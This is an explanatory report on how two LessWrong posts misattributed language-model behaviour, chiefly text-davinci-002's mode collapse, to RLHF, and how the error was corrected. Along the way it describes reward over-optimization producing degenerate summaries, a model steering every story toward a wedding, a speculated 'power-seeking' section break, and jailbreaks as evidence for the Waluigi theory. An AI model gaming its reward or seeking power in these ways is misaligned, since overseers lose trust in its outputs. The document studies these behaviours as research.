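# Misattributed causes in viral forum posts about language model behavior

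## How a language model gets its behavior, and what it means to misattribute a cause

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it in stages, and each stage can change traits of its writing, such as how varied its answers are, how reliably it follows instructions, and its tone. Users notice these traits quickly, but tracing one to the stage that produced it is much harder because they usually have no access to the training. In this report, misattribution means assigning an observed behavior to a cause that is false or that the evidence offered cannot establish.

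The main cases come from two widely read forum posts. In November 2022, a writer using the name janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that an OpenAI model repeatedly gave nearly the same answer where an untuned model's answers varied. Janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI had not used on that model. In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. Nardo supported this with some chat transcripts and an argument about fictional characters, but offered no training experiment.

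### Prediction, sampling and entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore differ from the first token drawn, after which the model is continuing two different texts.

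In the first and largest stage of training, developers show the model an enormous body of text and adjust the model to reduce a penalty at each position. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "hot", "cold", "good" and "salty" each follow "The soup was" a quarter of the time in the training text. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.25 has an average penalty of 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 has a penalty of almost zero when "hot" comes next and 6.6 bits when it doesn't, for an average of about 5 bits. This stage therefore favors a model whose probabilities match how often each word comes next in the text.

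Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 2 bits for the model that gives the four words equal chances and 0.24 bits for the model that is nearly certain of "hot".

Users can change the spread with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches 0 the top token's probability approaches 1. At T = 2 the lopsided soup distribution flattens to about 0.77 for "hot" and 0.08 for each of the rest, with an entropy of 1.15 bits. A report of repetitive output therefore means little unless it gives the temperature. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so if a tuned model ranks the candidates differently from the model it came from, temperature can't account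 for the difference.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. On its model page *davinci-002*, OpenAI says its base models can generate language or code but are not trained to follow instructions. (davinci-002 is a later base model, not text-davinci-002, the subject of janus's post.) A base model may therefore continue a request instead of obeying it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model family behind both of janus's test subjects, once received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more requests for stories. Writing prompts on the web often appear in lists, so more prompts are a plausible continuation.

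*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, which produced the InstructGPT models. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The penalty is still −log p, but applied to a much smaller and more uniform body of text. Usually, only the tokens of the answer count toward the penalty, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

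FeedME is OpenAI's name for a variant of SFT. The training set contains human-written answers plus answers that earlier models wrote and that human raters scored 7 out of 7. The ratings determine which model-written answers enter the training set, and the model then learns to imitate the answers in that set. No part of the procedure rewards the model for an answer it has just produced, though an outsider might miss this distinction and simply call the method "human feedback" because it uses human ratings.

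RLHF does. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, it starts from the SFT model and adds a second model, the reward model, whose job is to predict human preferences. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team fitted the reward model to the resulting pairs. It gives each answer a single number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is assumed to be

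P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that people kept using because it worked in early RLHF.

The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert writes the objective as

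J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt, y is an answer that π wrote, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The second term is the KL penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π writes. It is zero when π matches the reference model π_ref and grows as π moves away. β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and added the penalty to keep the model from over-optimizing the reward model, which means finding text that scores well for bad reasons.

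The soup example shows how this objective can reduce variety. If training reached the optimum, π would be proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). If the reference model gives each of the four words a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 1 for "hot" and 0 for the others, then the probability of "hot" rises to 0.48 with β = 1. With β = 0.25, it rises to 0.95, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.4.

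RLHF can narrow a model's output, and anyone who knew the formula had reason to suspect it. But SFT can do the same without a reward model. If "hot" fills the blank in 97 out of 100 fine-tuning examples, a model that fits them well will give "hot" a probability of about 0.97. Low entropy in the finished model therefore doesn't show whether the developer used RLHF or SFT.

### Two models that anyone could query and no outsider could inspect

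OpenAI sold access to its GPT-3 models through a programming interface (the API) and a web page called the Playground. Its incident report *Outage for text-davinci-002* (2022) shows that it was serving text-davinci-002 to customers of both in November 2022. The successor to that model was text-davinci-003. According to *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the training-data company Scale, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly scored model answers (FeedME, in the terms above), and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model (RLHF).

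Customers could send these models any prompt, set the temperature, draw many completions, and have the Playground color each token by its probability and list the most likely alternatives. They could also send the same prompt to davinci, the original base model. But they didn't have the training data or any record of the training steps. One commenter on janus's follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, expected experiments with the GPT-3 models to be hard because outsiders had basically no way of telling what data the models had learned from or how OpenAI had generated it. The commenter suggested training new models by different methods on known data.

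### Where the claims appeared

Both posts appeared on LessWrong, which its team describes as a community dedicated to improving reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, founded it in 2009. LessWrong's team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, opened in 2018, a narrower site for research on keeping powerful AI systems aligned with human values. According to the Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the two sites share a database, and some 50 to 100 vetted members can post to the Forum without review or promote other people's posts to it. Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, with an Omega symbol beside the title.

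Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the sum is a score called karma. LessWrong's guidance is that an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", which is different from "I checked this and it is true". In a table of vote strengths by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a strong vote is worth one to sixteen, depending on the voter's own karma. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* tag page lists Nardo's post with 638 points and 188 comments. That score could come from 638 newcomers, or from about 128 members with 500 karma who each cast a strong vote. Karma also affects visibility, because the front page balances a post's score against its age.

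Members of the Alignment Forum can post without a referee's approval, so its FAQ is generous in comparing this distributed rating to peer review. Readers post criticism afterwards in the comments, and anyone who stops at the end of the post will miss it. Nardo, for example, conceded in the comments that one conclusion had been too dramatic, but the post kept its original wording.

Pingbacks are the forum's version of citations. At the foot of each post, the forum lists other posts that link to it. It lists a post whether it endorses or rebuts the one it links to. The pingbacks under Nardo's post run from March 2023 to July 2026.

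### Four claims and two errors

A post about an oddity in a model can make any of four claims:

1. The behavior occurs.
2. The behavior differs from the base model's.
3. A given training step caused the difference.
4. A given mechanism explains how that step did it.

Writers easily conflate these. The original title of janus's post, "Mode collapse due to RLHF", asserts the first three in five words. Mode collapse is a strong loss of variety in a tuned model's outputs compared with its base model. A later forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defines it measurably as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs.

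Each claim needs different evidence, which gets much harder to get from one claim to the next. To show that a behavior occurs, a customer can sample many completions and publish the prompts and settings. To show that it differs from the base model's behavior, a customer can send the same prompts to both models, as janus did. A claim about a training step requires comparing two models that differ in that step and in as little else as possible. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 could not have isolated the effect of RLHF even if OpenAI had used it to train text-davinci-002. An RLHF model of the InstructGPT kind has already been through SFT, so either stage could cause a difference from the base model. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing the SFT model with the PPO model built from it. A claim about mechanism needs a prediction that rival mechanisms don't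 share.

The mode-collapse case involved a factual error. OpenAI knew how it had trained text-davinci-002, so a document or an informed employee could settle the question. When janus learned from several sources that the method was not RLHF, janus added a notice at the top, shortened the title, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text blamed RLHF for the model's behavior. The first two claims still held, because they rested on outputs that anyone with an account could check. The correction removed the support for the third claim, but it did not by itself establish that FeedME caused the collapse.

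The explanation in the Waluigi post had to be tested by experiment, because nobody could look up the answer. Nardo reasoned from the way stories pair heroes with villains, and from how little extra information it takes to specify a character's opposite once the character is specified. Nardo labels part of the argument a "tentative conjecture", but still concludes that RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to AI alignment if the theory is correct, and counts a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules) as good evidence for the theory. But a jailbreak would also succeed if training had never covered prompts of that kind. Separating the two explanations requires training models with and without the desirable property and measuring how easily each one produces the opposite. The theory may turn out to be right in some settings, but the error was to treat it as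 an established cause before anyone had run this test.

Nardo argued that RLHF makes matters worse, citing janus's finding that RLHF draws models toward fixed patterns of output. A commenter pointed out that the models in janus's post had not been trained with RLHF.

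## What users saw in text-davinci-002 and blamed on RLHF

Janus worked at Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, and experimented with GPT-3 as a hobby. Janus had built a tool for this called Loom, which shows alternative continuations of a text as a branching tree. Anyone who writes this way soon notices when a model's continuations stop differing. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, dated 8 November 2022, mostly documents janus's observations of this through screenshots of prompts, answers and token probabilities, with commentary.

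Scott Alexander made the same claim about the cause before janus's post. His Astral Codex Ten article *Janus' GPT Wrangling* described some of janus's findings and attributed them to training that "rewarded" good answers and "punished" bad ones. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 20 September, seven weeks before janus's post.

### One answer to an odd question

Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1 and sampled several completions. Nearly all said, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. Token probabilities were often above 99%. The base model davinci gave varied answers. text-davinci-002 also answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template.

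Those token probabilities explain why whole answers repeated. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce that exact answer in about 60% of samples. If every token has a probability of 0.9, which is still high, it will do so in about 0.5% of samples.

This shows that the behavior occurs and that davinci doesn't share it, at least for these questions. Low variety isn't a fault in itself, though. Someone who asks whether a bridge is safe wants the best available answer every time, not a "no" in one sample out of five. The bug answer is odd because it wrongly denies that bugs are real.

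Janus first thought that text-davinci-002 had learned a stock reply to controversial questions from its fine-tuning data, and that "Are bugs real?" looked enough like one to trigger it. This wouldn't require reinforcement learning, since a few hundred example answers in the same diplomatic style could plausibly teach a model the habit. Janus dropped this explanation after seeing what text-davinci-002 did with fiction.

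### The narrator who kept leaving

A greentext is a story in the style of the message board 4chan, told in short lines and usually about a narrator called anon. Janus asked for one about a lawyer representing LaMDA, a Google chat model. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had claimed earlier in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient and had found it a lawyer. Anon left soon after the story began in one completion after another. Janus then regenerated the story from a slightly later point and got essentially the same events. The Google employee in the story was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and, in one case, "crestfallen".

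Janus doubted that the fine-tuning data contained any greentexts about language models with lawyers, let alone several with the same weak ending, so text-davinci-002 was unlikely to have memorized this one. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus concluded that the loss of variety had generalized to unfamiliar prompts, and that a fairly small amount of RLHF had changed how the model generalizes.

The first half of this argument is reasonable, although it depends on a guess about data that janus couldn't see. It rules out memorized greentext endings, but not a broader habit, such as wrapping up quickly and without conflict. A model could learn that habit from thousands of short, polite, complete answers and then apply it to a story. An unfamiliar prompt also isn't evidence for one training method over another, because a greentext about LaMDA's lawyer would have been as different from the prompts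 used in RLHF as from a set of examples for imitation.

Janus also used the story to contrast text-davinci-002 with base models in terms of simulator theory, the view that a language model simulates the processes that could have written the text so far. On this view, a prompt leaves many possible worlds open, and each sample from a base model explores a different one. Text-davinci-002 gave almost no probability to most continuations that fit the prompt, including ones that OpenAI would have had no reason to discourage. Janus wrote that this looked more like the behavior of a goal-directed agent than of a simulator, but admitted to not knowing what the resemblance meant, and the post includes no experiment to test it.

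### Random numbers

The random-number tests are the best evidence in the post because they have a known right answer. Janus asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100, and Ian McKenzie, a collaborator, plotted the probability of every possible reply. Davinci's distribution was fairly flat, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002's had a much taller peak at 97. Rewording the prompt often moved the peak, usually to 33 or 42, and the top number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

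"Biased toward 97" covers anything from a mild preference to a severe collapse, depending on the wording of the prompt. If one number has a probability of 10%, the entropy can still be as high as 6.45 bits, close to the 6.66 bits of a uniform choice among 101 integers. At 70%, it can't exceed 2.9 bits.

Astral Codex Ten had reported a different number. For one prompt, the newer GPT-3 almost always chose 63, with 66 the usual second choice, although the displayed probability of 63 was only 36%. A temperature below 1 or a small number of draws could produce this gap. Alexander used the same temperature for the older model and concluded that the difference in behavior came from the training. That follows, but "the training" includes every step between the two models.

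Janus noted a possible confounder in that people are bad at choosing random numbers, so a model that accurately predicts a person's reply should be biased too. To avoid this, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still gave lopsided probabilities, now favoring the highest number on the die. This answers the objection fairly well, although a person might also invent the roll they report.

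Then janus found an exception. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 spread its probabilities over numbers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci did. Putting the same code inside a chat mostly removed the effect. So the model could still spread its probabilities evenly after training, but did so less often in some formats, chiefly those that resemble a conversation with a user. One would expect fine-tuning on questions and answers to produce this pattern whether the developer used SFT or RLHF.

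### Turning up the temperature

Janus tested whether text-davinci-002 was behaving like its base model at a lower temperature, as some people who heard about these results had suggested. If it was, raising the temperature should have undone the effect. On the question about bugs, a temperature of 1.4 changed very little. At 1.9 the completions soon broke down into word salad, but until then they stayed close to the usual template.

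The arithmetic of sampling shows how this can happen. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 tokens that would make no sense share the remaining 0.01%. Raising the temperature has the following effect:

| Share of probability | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 99% | 91% | 39% |
| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.99% | 7% | 10% |
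| 50,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.01% | 3% | 51% |

The sensible alternatives never get more than a small share, because the nonsensical tokens are so numerous that they overtake them first.

The results at two temperature settings on one question are enough to reject the cooling explanation for that prompt. If someone cooled a model to temperature T₀, sampling it at temperature T is the same as sampling the original at T × T₀. Suppose the base model starts producing word salad at about 1.2. For text-davinci-002 to do so at 1.9, T₀ would have to be at least 0.63. Sampling at 1.4 would then be like sampling the base model at 0.88 or above, which should give many different answers, but Janus saw almost none.

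For random numbers, janus found that text-davinci-002's ranking of the integers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that 42 often came first in both. Temperature can't explain this difference either, because it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

Janus also considered fixing this by removing any token with an extremely high probability and rescaling the rest. The most likely alternatives were mostly sensible words, so this might work in some cases. It fails as a general method because some tokens should have a probability near 1, such as the second half of a word whose first half is already in the text. The software would need a way to distinguish these tokens from those whose high probability was unjustified.

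This evidence helps describe how the model changed, but it doesn't show which training step caused the change, because SFT and RLHF can both reorder a model's candidates. A later page on Gwern Branwen's website, *mode collapse*, makes the same point about temperature in general terms and lists both instruction-tuning and RLHF as causes.

### Endings that came back

In dynamical systems, an "attractor" is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. Janus borrowed the word for an output pattern that a model returns to after someone alters its text. To test for one, janus took text-davinci-002's temperature-0 answer about bugs, changed a few words, deleted everything after the change and let the model continue.

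In the first test, janus replaced a single word in the opening sentence. The new continuation fit the change but ended with almost the same conclusion, that each person must decide whether bugs are real. In the second, janus rewrote part of the next sentence to say that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the closing sentence was still identical to the original. After further edits, one continuation ended with a different conclusion, that bugs probably are real, but the token probabilities stayed high.

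These tests show that the sameness didn't come only from a chance first token that fixed everything after it. But both edits kept the statement that there is no one answer. Any competent text predictor should expect a writer who opens that way to end that way too, so no special pull toward the ending is needed to explain it. A better test would have replaced the opening with a flat assertion that bugs exist, then counted how many of, say, 100 continuations still ended by leaving it up to the reader.

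Janus reported finding no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. The search was informal, and Janus did not say how many prompts it covered.

### Hand-picked prompts and an awkward choice of base model

Janus acknowledged in the post that not every prompt caused collapse. Question-and-answer formats and instructions were very likely to cause it, as were prompts whose later text could be copied from earlier text. When given the chance to repeat a summary, text-davinci-002 did so nearly verbatim at temperature 1, while davinci did not. For other prompts, text-davinci-002 gave varied completions. Janus chose all of these prompts by hand, often because something strange had already happened, so they don't show how common collapse was in ordinary use.

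Small changes to the prompt could also reverse a conclusion about the model. Riley Goodside, who was posting experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, had asked it to describe the shapes of letters, and its descriptions were so bad that it seemed not to know what letters look like. Janus recognized the style of text-davinci-002 in the way the descriptions kept reusing rectangles and curved lines. Janus then got fairly accurate descriptions from the same model with a prompt containing several examples that each described a letter differently. The examples may have helped in more than one way, but a lack of knowledge was clearly not the only reason for the bad answers.

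Janus acknowledged in a footnote that davinci probably wasn't the model from which OpenAI had made text-davinci-002. The likelier candidate was code-davinci-002, which had gone through further pretraining. Janus had checked code-davinci-002's random numbers and found them typically very similar to davinci's and just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's, so the choice of base model probably doesn't matter much for that test. The post includes no such check for the bug question, the greentext or the attractors, so some of the differences between davinci and text-davinci-002 there could come from the extra pretraining.

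With the Python prompt, the choice of base model even reverses the apparent effect of tuning. Text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of numbers than davinci, so tuning seems to have made the numbers more random. But code-davinci-002's distribution was flatter still, so if it was the real base model, tuning made the numbers less random here too.

Janus took the similarity of the two untuned models as a sign that extra pretraining affects a model's choice of random numbers far less than RLHF does. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that something in the tuning mattered more than the extra pretraining, because Janus varied prompts, temperatures and fragments of text but not individual training steps.

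### Why RLHF looked like the cause

RLHF was a sensible first guess given what was known in 2022. Next-token training rewards calibration, which means events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model asked to roll a fair die should give each face the same probability. A model that is nearly certain of an arbitrary answer seems to have been trained on a different kind of objective.

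Reinforcement learning has such an objective. Without a KL penalty, a model maximizes its average reward by always giving the answer with the highest score, however small the margin. Suppose a reward model gives the answer 97 a score of 1.01 and each of the other 100 integers a score of 1.00, for no good reason. The best policy would then output 97 every time.

With a KL penalty, the result depends on β. Suppose the reference model is uniform over the 101 integers. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes 97 about 1.1 times as likely as any other number, a difference too small for users to notice. With β = 0.002, it gives 97 a probability of about 60%. The same reward model can therefore cause no visible collapse or a severe one, so we can't predict which will happen just from knowing that a developer used RLHF.

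OpenAI researchers had already worried about this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for including the KL penalty, the first being to deter the model from collapsing to a single mode. More recent theory supports the worry. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that the objective itself tends to favor a concentrated output under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. With the standard penalty, two answers with the same reward have the same ratio of probabilities at the optimum as in the reference model, so a correct but rare answer stays rare.

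The attractors made janus even more suspicious. Next-token training scores each prediction separately, while RLHF scores a finished answer and adjusts all the steps that led to it. A model that keeps returning to one ending looks as if someone had rewarded it for that ending.

This reasoning compared RLHF with pretraining but left out SFT, which can make a model just as certain of its answers. Choosing examples by the rating of the whole answer, as FeedME does, also favors particular endings. If RLHF would produce this kind of narrowing 90% of the time and SFT 60% of the time, seeing it would multiply the odds in favor of RLHF by only 1.5. Those numbers are invented, but a strong conclusion would require believing that SFT hardly ever narrows a model, and janus gave no evidence for that.

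### Two models that did learn from a reward

Janus included two examples of collapse in other models. In both, OpenAI had optimized a language model against a reward. Janus later cited them to argue that RLHF can cause mode collapse, even though it hadn't done so in text-davinci-002.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They started with models fine-tuned on summaries the posters had written, then applied RLHF with a KL penalty. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large.

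The team also tested the effect of optimizing harder against the reward model. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of models with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

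An appendix shows summaries written by a heavily over-optimized model. The original posts are about a landlord who won't repair a fridge, a roommate who pockets rent, and a man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The summaries keep the rough content of each post but follow the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, often "postponees" it, and this is "negatively effecting" various areas of life "thoghtwise". Each summary ends with a rude plea for a change of policy, usually with "pls halp".

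This is much better causal evidence than anything janus could get from text-davinci-002, because the researchers varied the strength of optimization themselves. But across the series they measured only human preference, not entropy or the variety of the summaries, and the evidence for a single template is a table of eight samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post, disputes the general charge against RLHF using evidence from text-davinci-003, but accepts that over-optimized models have lower entropy.

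The summarizer is also a poor comparison for text-davinci-002. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this kind of failure as a shift in the data. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like the ones used to train the reward model, so the reward model's scores become inaccurate, but the language model is still trained to raise them. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on the comparisons that resemble the current answers. This kind of failure produces text that scores well but reads badly. Text-davinci-002's answers were bland and repetitive, but they were in good English, and a rater could easily have approved of them.

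As a joke, janus put the table of samples into a prompt, with each normal summary beside its over-optimized version, and got a language model to produce more in the same style. A few examples were enough to reproduce a pattern that had originally come from reinforcement learning. This undercuts the post's main conclusion, because it shows that one can't infer the training method from the style of the output.

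The other example is an anecdote that janus heard from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the summarization paper, and retold as "something like this". A team at OpenAI trained a GPT model with a reward for positive sentiment and accidentally optimized it too far. Whatever prompt they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano said the team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction.

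The story comes without samples, settings or measurements. Alexander also tells it on Astral Codex Ten, but he got it from janus, so the two versions don't corroborate each other. In both, the reward came from a program that rated how positive the text was, not from a model of which answers people prefer. Strictly speaking, this was reinforcement learning without human feedback, and it's evidence about optimizing too hard for a simple score.

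Text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while every story seemed to be drawn toward the wedding party. Janus suggested that RLHF models might begin with many separate attractors, which merge into one as optimization continues. Janus also thought the section break might be a case of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to where more outcomes remain available, because a new story isn't constrained by what happened in the old one. On this basis, janus predicted that the model would insert section breaks more often when the prompt offered no short route to a wedding, and more often still after further optimization. As far as Christiano knew, nobody at OpenAI had looked into it further.

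### How the assumption became "unquestioned"

After learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, janus added an account of the mistake to the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus couldn't remember exactly how the idea had become "an unquestioned assumption", but may have taken silence for agreement. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about the odd things this model did "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected, though some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained it. The post's acknowledgments thank people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions.

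The lack of objections is weak evidence that the claim was true. It matters only if the people who saw the claim knew how the model was trained and were free to say so. An OpenAI employee might have known but not been free to talk, and everyone else may have been relying on the same rumor. Janus found the assumption that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF all over Twitter and in other people's articles, usually based on the belief that text-davinci-002 was InstructGPT and that InstructGPT was RLHF. Janus apologized for helping to spread the assumption, and in a footnote expressed disbelief that no LessWrong reader had challenged an unsupported claim in the post's title.

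Janus also admitted that the model's behavior had strengthened the belief that OpenAI had used RLHF. Janus expected reinforcement learning to produce near-certain answers and recurring endings, so each new oddity seemed to confirm the belief, and RLHF was then used to explain the oddity.

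## What OpenAI's documents said, and how the post was corrected

People who took text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model were right that OpenAI called it an InstructGPT model. But OpenAI used that name for models it had trained in several different ways. Until late November 2022, a footnote was its main public hint that the models it sold differed from those in its paper.

### The January announcement and the March paper

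On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, wrote the announcement. They called RLHF the "core technique" for training InstructGPT and described its steps, from human-written demonstrations through the reward model to PPO. They also reported that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A customer would naturally assume that the models on sale were the ones they described.

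In a footnote to the sentence about the new default, Lowe and Leike wrote that the deployed models were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. They said OpenAI would describe this method in a forthcoming publication, but didn't name it or say whether it involved reinforcement learning.

Someone who read the footnote would have known not to apply the published recipe to the API models without checking, but they couldn't have worked out that OpenAI had dropped PPO, because a new reward model or a weaker KL penalty would also have counted as "slightly different".

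The InstructGPT paper followed in March and made the name harder to interpret. It defined InstructGPT as the product of RLHF, but its description of where the prompts came from also used the name for earlier Playground models, which OpenAI had deployed in January 2021 and trained only on demonstrations. By the spring of 2022, the name covered those early models, the paper's RLHF models, and a set of API models whose training OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Knowing that text-davinci-002 was an InstructGPT model therefore wasn't enough to determine how OpenAI had trained it.

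### Eleven days in November

Janus corrected the mode-collapse post on 19 November 2022, eleven days after publishing it. In a notice at the top, janus cited "multiple credible sources" without naming them or describing their evidence. A little further down, janus wrote only that the model "probably" hadn't gone through RLHF. The same evening, janus copied the notice into a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would see it.

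Janus had found OpenAI's footnote only that day, almost ten months after it appeared, and believed OpenAI had published nothing else about the difference. The correction therefore relied mostly on private testimony that readers couldn't check. Janus was still right to publish the correction, since the original claim had no testimony to support it.

Janus also read too much into the footnote. The deployed models used the same human feedback data as the RLHF models, which to janus seemed to confirm an earlier suspicion that text-davinci-002 had learned from judgments of finished outputs. But the data included demonstrations, which a model can imitate without anyone scoring its answers. The suspicion was still partly correct, because FeedME selects its examples by ratings of whole answers.

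### The model index

OpenAI eventually answered the question on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". It sorted its InstructGPT models by training method:

| Training method | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 |
| PPO against a reward model (RLHF) | text-davinci-003 |

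FeedME was short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI described it as distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of others. *GPT is something really wide* paraphrases OpenAI as saying that these outputs were the best completions from all of the company's models. OpenAI wrote that its SFT and PPO models had been trained much like the ones in the paper, but did not say this about the FeedME models. It has since taken the index down, though an archived copy survives.

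Forum users disagree about when the index appeared. In 2025, one LessWrong user dated it to October 2022. But a commenter on janus's update, who must have been writing after 19 November, said that OpenAI had "just released" it and that it listed text-davinci-003 as an RLHF model. Scale gives 28 November as the release date of text-davinci-003, so the version the commenter described, which settled the matter, was almost certainly published on or after that date. An October version without text-davinci-003 might have existed, but late November is the better date because nobody in the November discussion seems to have known of an earlier version.

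The one-month difference affects how much blame janus deserves. If OpenAI had published the index in October, the answer would already have been in the company's documentation when janus posted the false claim. With a late November date, the only published warning janus missed about the API models was a footnote that didn't identify the method.

### Reading "mystery method" for "RLHF"

Apart from the new title and the notice, janus left *Mysteries of mode collapse* unchanged. The summary still lists text-davinci-002 among models "that have undergone RLHF training", and janus still asks in a later passage why RLHF made the model's random numbers so biased. The "mystery method" substitution applies only where the text names RLHF as this model's training method. Conjecture's copy of the post has the same notice.

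Leaving the old text in place lets readers see exactly what janus claimed and keeps the early comments understandable. But readers have to correct the text themselves, and anyone who follows a link to a passage halfway down may never see the instruction to do so. The notice also went out of date within weeks, when OpenAI published the index and the method became known. It still doesn't mention FeedME. The explanation is in the comments under the separate update.

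Janus wrote that the correction affected "not much besides the title", which is right for the observations. The substitution also works in many sentences about text-davinci-002. For example, one can still ask why the mystery method made the model's random numbers less random, provided that the tuning caused this and not some difference between the base models.

In other places the substitution isn't enough. Janus wrote that reduced entropy is "certainly characteristic" of the outputs of RLHF models. The instruction doesn't apply to this claim because it is about RLHF models in general, even though most of the post's evidence for it came from text-davinci-002. The random-number section has the same problem, since it introduces its results as a finding about "RLHF models", but after the correction they are results for a FeedME model.

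Janus's hypothesis that an RLHF model's attractors merge as optimization continues loses all its support. Janus's example of the early stage was text-davinci-002, and the example of the late stage was OpenAI's wedding-party model. The two were trained with different methods, so they can't be early and late stages of the same training process.

The correction also makes janus's first explanation, a stock reply learned from fine-tuning examples, more plausible. After the index came out, a commenter suggested much the same explanation and named FeedME as the cause. The model might have learned that "there is no one answer" is a good reply to questions such as "Are ghosts real?" and then extended it to a question about bugs. Janus's objection about the LaMDA greentext still has some force. But now that imitation is known to be the training method, the obvious next question is what habits the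 examples contained, and janus's post does little to answer it.

The person who curated the post for LessWrong (chose it to be featured) had praised it for showing how RLHF changes language models. They later added that they probably wouldn't have curated it if they had known about the error, though they still found it interesting. Another commenter still found the results very interesting, because they now implied that further fine-tuning alone could change a model's distribution this much. Janus's estimate of the damage is therefore reasonable for the screenshots but much too low for the argument about training.

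### RLHF at one remove

RLHF could still have contributed, because FeedME examples included answers written by other models. A commenter on the update had asked Leike on Twitter which models wrote the answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Leike replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", and that probably very few, if any, came from base models.

The commenter hypothesized that one of the earlier models might have gone through RLHF and already acquired the attractors. Supervised fine-tuning would then have copied them into text-davinci-002, and it would be reasonable to say that RLHF had shaped the behavior. The commenter noted, however, that Leike hadn't said how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human-written answers, earlier FeedME models, or something else.

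The copying step is plausible. If an RLHF model writes all the training examples and picks 97 as its random number 60% of the time, a model that fits those examples perfectly will do the same. The second model will have a narrow distribution that came from reinforcement learning, even though it was never trained that way itself.

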